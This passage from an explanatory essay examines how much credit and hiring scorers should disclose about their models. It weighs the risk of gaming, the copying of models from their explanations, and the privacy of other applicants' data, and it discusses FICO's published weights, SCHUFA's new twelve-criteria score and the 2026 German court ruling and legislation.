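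Secrecy discourages honest improvement as well as cheating, since people can't work towards a standard they don't know. The risk of gaming therefore justifies secrecy only about facts that people can fake more easily than they can change. It gives a lender no reason to hide that it rewards a credit history of more than five years, because knowing this doesn't make anybody's history longer.

A lender can also choose a rule that still works after it is published. This matters most for lending apps that score people on how they use their phones, because phone use is much easier to change than a payment record. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, fit rules that account for how hard each behaviour is to change. In a field experiment in Kenya, these rules outperformed rules fitted in the usual way.

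Suppose the number of evening texts and the regularity of a person's top-ups both predict repayment. Anyone can send more texts, so once people know the rule, the texts stop predicting repayment. A rule that relies mainly on top-ups is somewhat less accurate than one that makes full use of texts would be if nobody reacted, but it keeps working after the lender publishes it.

Checking the facts is another defence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding the risk of an audit to this kind of game. If a false line on a CV is worth €2,000 to a candidate and getting caught costs him €6,000, lying pays only when:

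(1 − chance of a check) × 2,000 > chance of a check × 6,000

If an employer checks more than a quarter of such claims, candidates can expect to lose more than they gain by lying, so the employer can publish its rubric. Checks cost money, but the employer needs some anyway, because candidates can guess from the job advertisement that it wants experience with stock-planning software.

### Copying the model

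Each explanation reveals a little about the model, and someone who collects enough detailed ones can build a close copy. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that some kinds of explanation reveal a model much faster than its decisions alone would. The owner may then lose its trade secret without having published it. Anyone with the copy can also privately test changes to an application, which makes the system easier to game.

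As Rudin pointed out, inspectable models are the easiest to copy. One good notice reveals the whole of a three-line scorecard, whereas a notice about a boosted model describes only how it treats one applicant and similar people.

The risk depends on how people get the explanations. It is serious if anyone can submit thousands of invented applicants through a website and receive a detailed explanation for each. It is much smaller if a lender sends one letter to each person it refuses, because a competitor would have to persuade many strangers to hand over their letters. Freiesleben and colleagues include a limit on the number of requests in their proposal for what-if access. Such a limit would let a refused applicant test a few changes but would slow down mass collection.

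A copy of SCHUFA's formula would also be of limited use to a competitor, because the competitor would still need each applicant's payment record and the copy would go out of date when SCHUFA next changed its model. A vendor of hiring software has more to lose, because a copy of its model would work on any CV a candidate sends in.

### Other people's data

An applicant can check the arithmetic in her own explanation, but she can't tell from one case whether the company uses the rule it describes, so the expert in CK's case wanted CK to see a list of other people's scores. If the agency had said that it gave age, address and sex equal weight, and the other scores hadn't fit that rule, she would have known that its explanation was false.

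Deployers may have grounds to withhold other applicants' records, since those people never agreed to have them used to help someone else. They may still be identifiable after their names are removed. Suppose each record gives a person's credit score, district, sex and exact date of birth, and the district has 20,000 residents. With 80 years of birthdays and two sexes, there are about 58,400 possible combinations. If each were equally likely, about 71% of residents would be the only person in the district with theirs, so a neighbour who knew someone's date of birth could often find that person's credit score.

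Giving the year of birth instead of the full date leaves 160 combinations, each shared by about 125 residents. If the agency scores people by age group, CK could nearly always check the rule just as well with the year. An authority can reduce detail in this way only if it knows how the score works, which is one reason to let it see the model.

The Court of Justice applied the same procedure to other people's data as to trade secrets. The company gives the data to the authority or court, which decides what the applicant may see. The authority could also run the comparison itself and tell her only whether the explanation fitted. Kroll and colleagues' proofs could show her that the agency had applied the same rule to everyone.

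Questions about invented applicants would avoid the privacy problem because they involve nobody's file. CK could ask, for example, what score a woman of her age would get in another district. But a company that answers many such questions makes its model easier to copy, so it can't reduce both risks without limiting what she can ask.

### What FICO publishes

FICO, whose scores most large American lenders use, publishes rough weights for five categories. Payment history counts for 35% of the score, the amounts a person owes for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, new credit for 10% and the mix of credit types for 10%. FICO says a category's importance can differ from person to person.

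These weights show people which parts of their credit record to look after, and are of almost no use to a rival or a cheat. But nobody can use them to check a score, because a woman with one late payment can't work out from "35%" whether it lowered her score by 15 points or 90. The "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet described to CK is less informative and has the same limitation. American borrowers learn more from the individual factors that lenders must give them when refusing credit.

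### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA has disclosed more. In March 2026 it announced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of about 100 and is meant to be understandable to consumers, as mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. The score runs from 100 to 999 points, according to *Bis zu 999 Punkte*.

In 2014 a court protected the credit agency's weights as trade secrets, but the agency evidently thinks it can now publish its criteria and stay in business. Its main asset is probably its data on some 68 million people, which competitors cannot get by reading the criteria. This weakens the trade secrecy argument for credit agencies in general, though less so for vendors that have a clever model but no data.

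Consumer advocates have been less pleased. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints that advice centres received from March to May. Some people's ratings fell when the new score arrived, although their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts scored 695. Others asked SCHUFA what had lowered their scores and got only general information. The federation picked striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

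The complaints include some evidence on gaming, though not the kind lenders usually fear. People feel they have to avoid changing banks or electricity suppliers because they believe they would lose points. Nobody in the report describes faking anything. A customer who keeps an expensive account for this reason is neither deceiving the lender nor becoming a safer borrower. Secrecy would not have helped him, since he would have lost the points by switching without knowing why. Once people could see what counted, they could object to it, and SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for changes of contract.

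Publishing a formula also lets outsiders find and dispute criteria that stand in for facts a score should not use, which would be hard to do if the formula were secret. One criterion is the age of a person's oldest credit card, which can stand in for the person's own age, since a 22-year-old can't have had a card for 15 years. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* reports that a consumer advice centre considers the complaint about unfairness to younger people only partly true.

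A company can protect its secrets quite effectively by publishing one model and selling another. SCHUFA has published the twelve criteria behind one score, but reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found in September that it also runs other models, including a separate score for mortgages. An applicant refused a mortgage could study all twelve criteria and learn nothing about the score the bank had used. *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that SCHUFA rejects the charge of opacity.

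### New German rules on what SCHUFA must reveal

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on requests that four people made in 2023 about SCHUFA's old score. SCHUFA had told them their scores and the types of data it used, and a court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose more. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports that the federal court set those judgments aside. Under the GDPR, SCHUFA has to explain its calculation only if the score was decisive for something serious, such as the refusal of a contract. The court will presume that it was if a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends a company the score. If the score was decisive, SCHUFA's 2023 letters were not enough. The Dresden court must now decide how much detail SCHUFA owes.

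The presumption helps applicants a great deal, because they can't see how the bank makes its decisions. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes it but objects that people get an explanation only after they have been harmed. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year can't use the right to an explanation to find out how SCHUFA rates her now.

A new German law has since filled much of this gap. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. The text, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), doesn't make disclosure depend on a refusal. Anyone who asks must receive:

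- the data and criteria behind the score;
- the relative weights of the criteria that influence it most;
- an account of how much the score means;
- the scores the company has produced about them, and who received them.

The last item should reveal a mortgage score if the law covers that score. The federation of consumer organisations has asked whether the law reliably covers every external credit score.

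German lawmakers also barred scores from using a person's age, sex, name or address data, or payments into and out of bank accounts. A score in Germany could therefore no longer use the three facts that the expert mentioned in CK's case, her date of birth, address and sex. One complaint about SCHUFA's new score concerned how long a person has lived at an address, and a court may have to decide whether that counts as address data.

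The wording covers estimates of the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, if a company uses them to decide on a contract with that person, so it isn't restricted to credit. A score for how likely a candidate is to stay in a job might qualify, but a score for how well their CV matches the job advertisement probably would not.

### Who can safely receive what

Most of these conflicts depend on who receives the information. The exact points for every district might be useful to a competitor, but giving them to a regulator might be harmless because the GDPR binds its staff to professional secrecy.

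| Audience | What it can usually receive | What a deployer may have grounds to keep from it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The criteria, their rough weights and test results for different groups | Exact points for facts that people can easily fake |
| The affected person | Their own data and scores, who received them, the reasons, and changes that would have altered the result | Other people's files, and the full formula of a valuable model |
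| A regulator | The whole model, every special score, and the data needed to test them | Very little |
| A court | The model and any comparison cases that bear on the dispute | Material that doesn't bear on the dispute |

A court has more difficulty than a regulator in keeping a formula secret, because both sides normally see the evidence. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a judge restrict a document to a few people, but they must include at least one person from each side and the lawyers. In a case like CK's, that person would be the applicant, from whom the company wants to keep the formula. The judge could let her see it on condition that she tells nobody, or read it alone and give her a summary. The summary protects the company better, but it leaves her unable to point out a mistake that the judge has missed.

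Giving regulators the whole model protects applicants only if the regulators study it. In Germany, state data protection authorities supervise the credit agencies. When members of parliament asked how many entries in the agencies' files were wrong, the federal government replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) that it had no findings and referred them to the state authorities.
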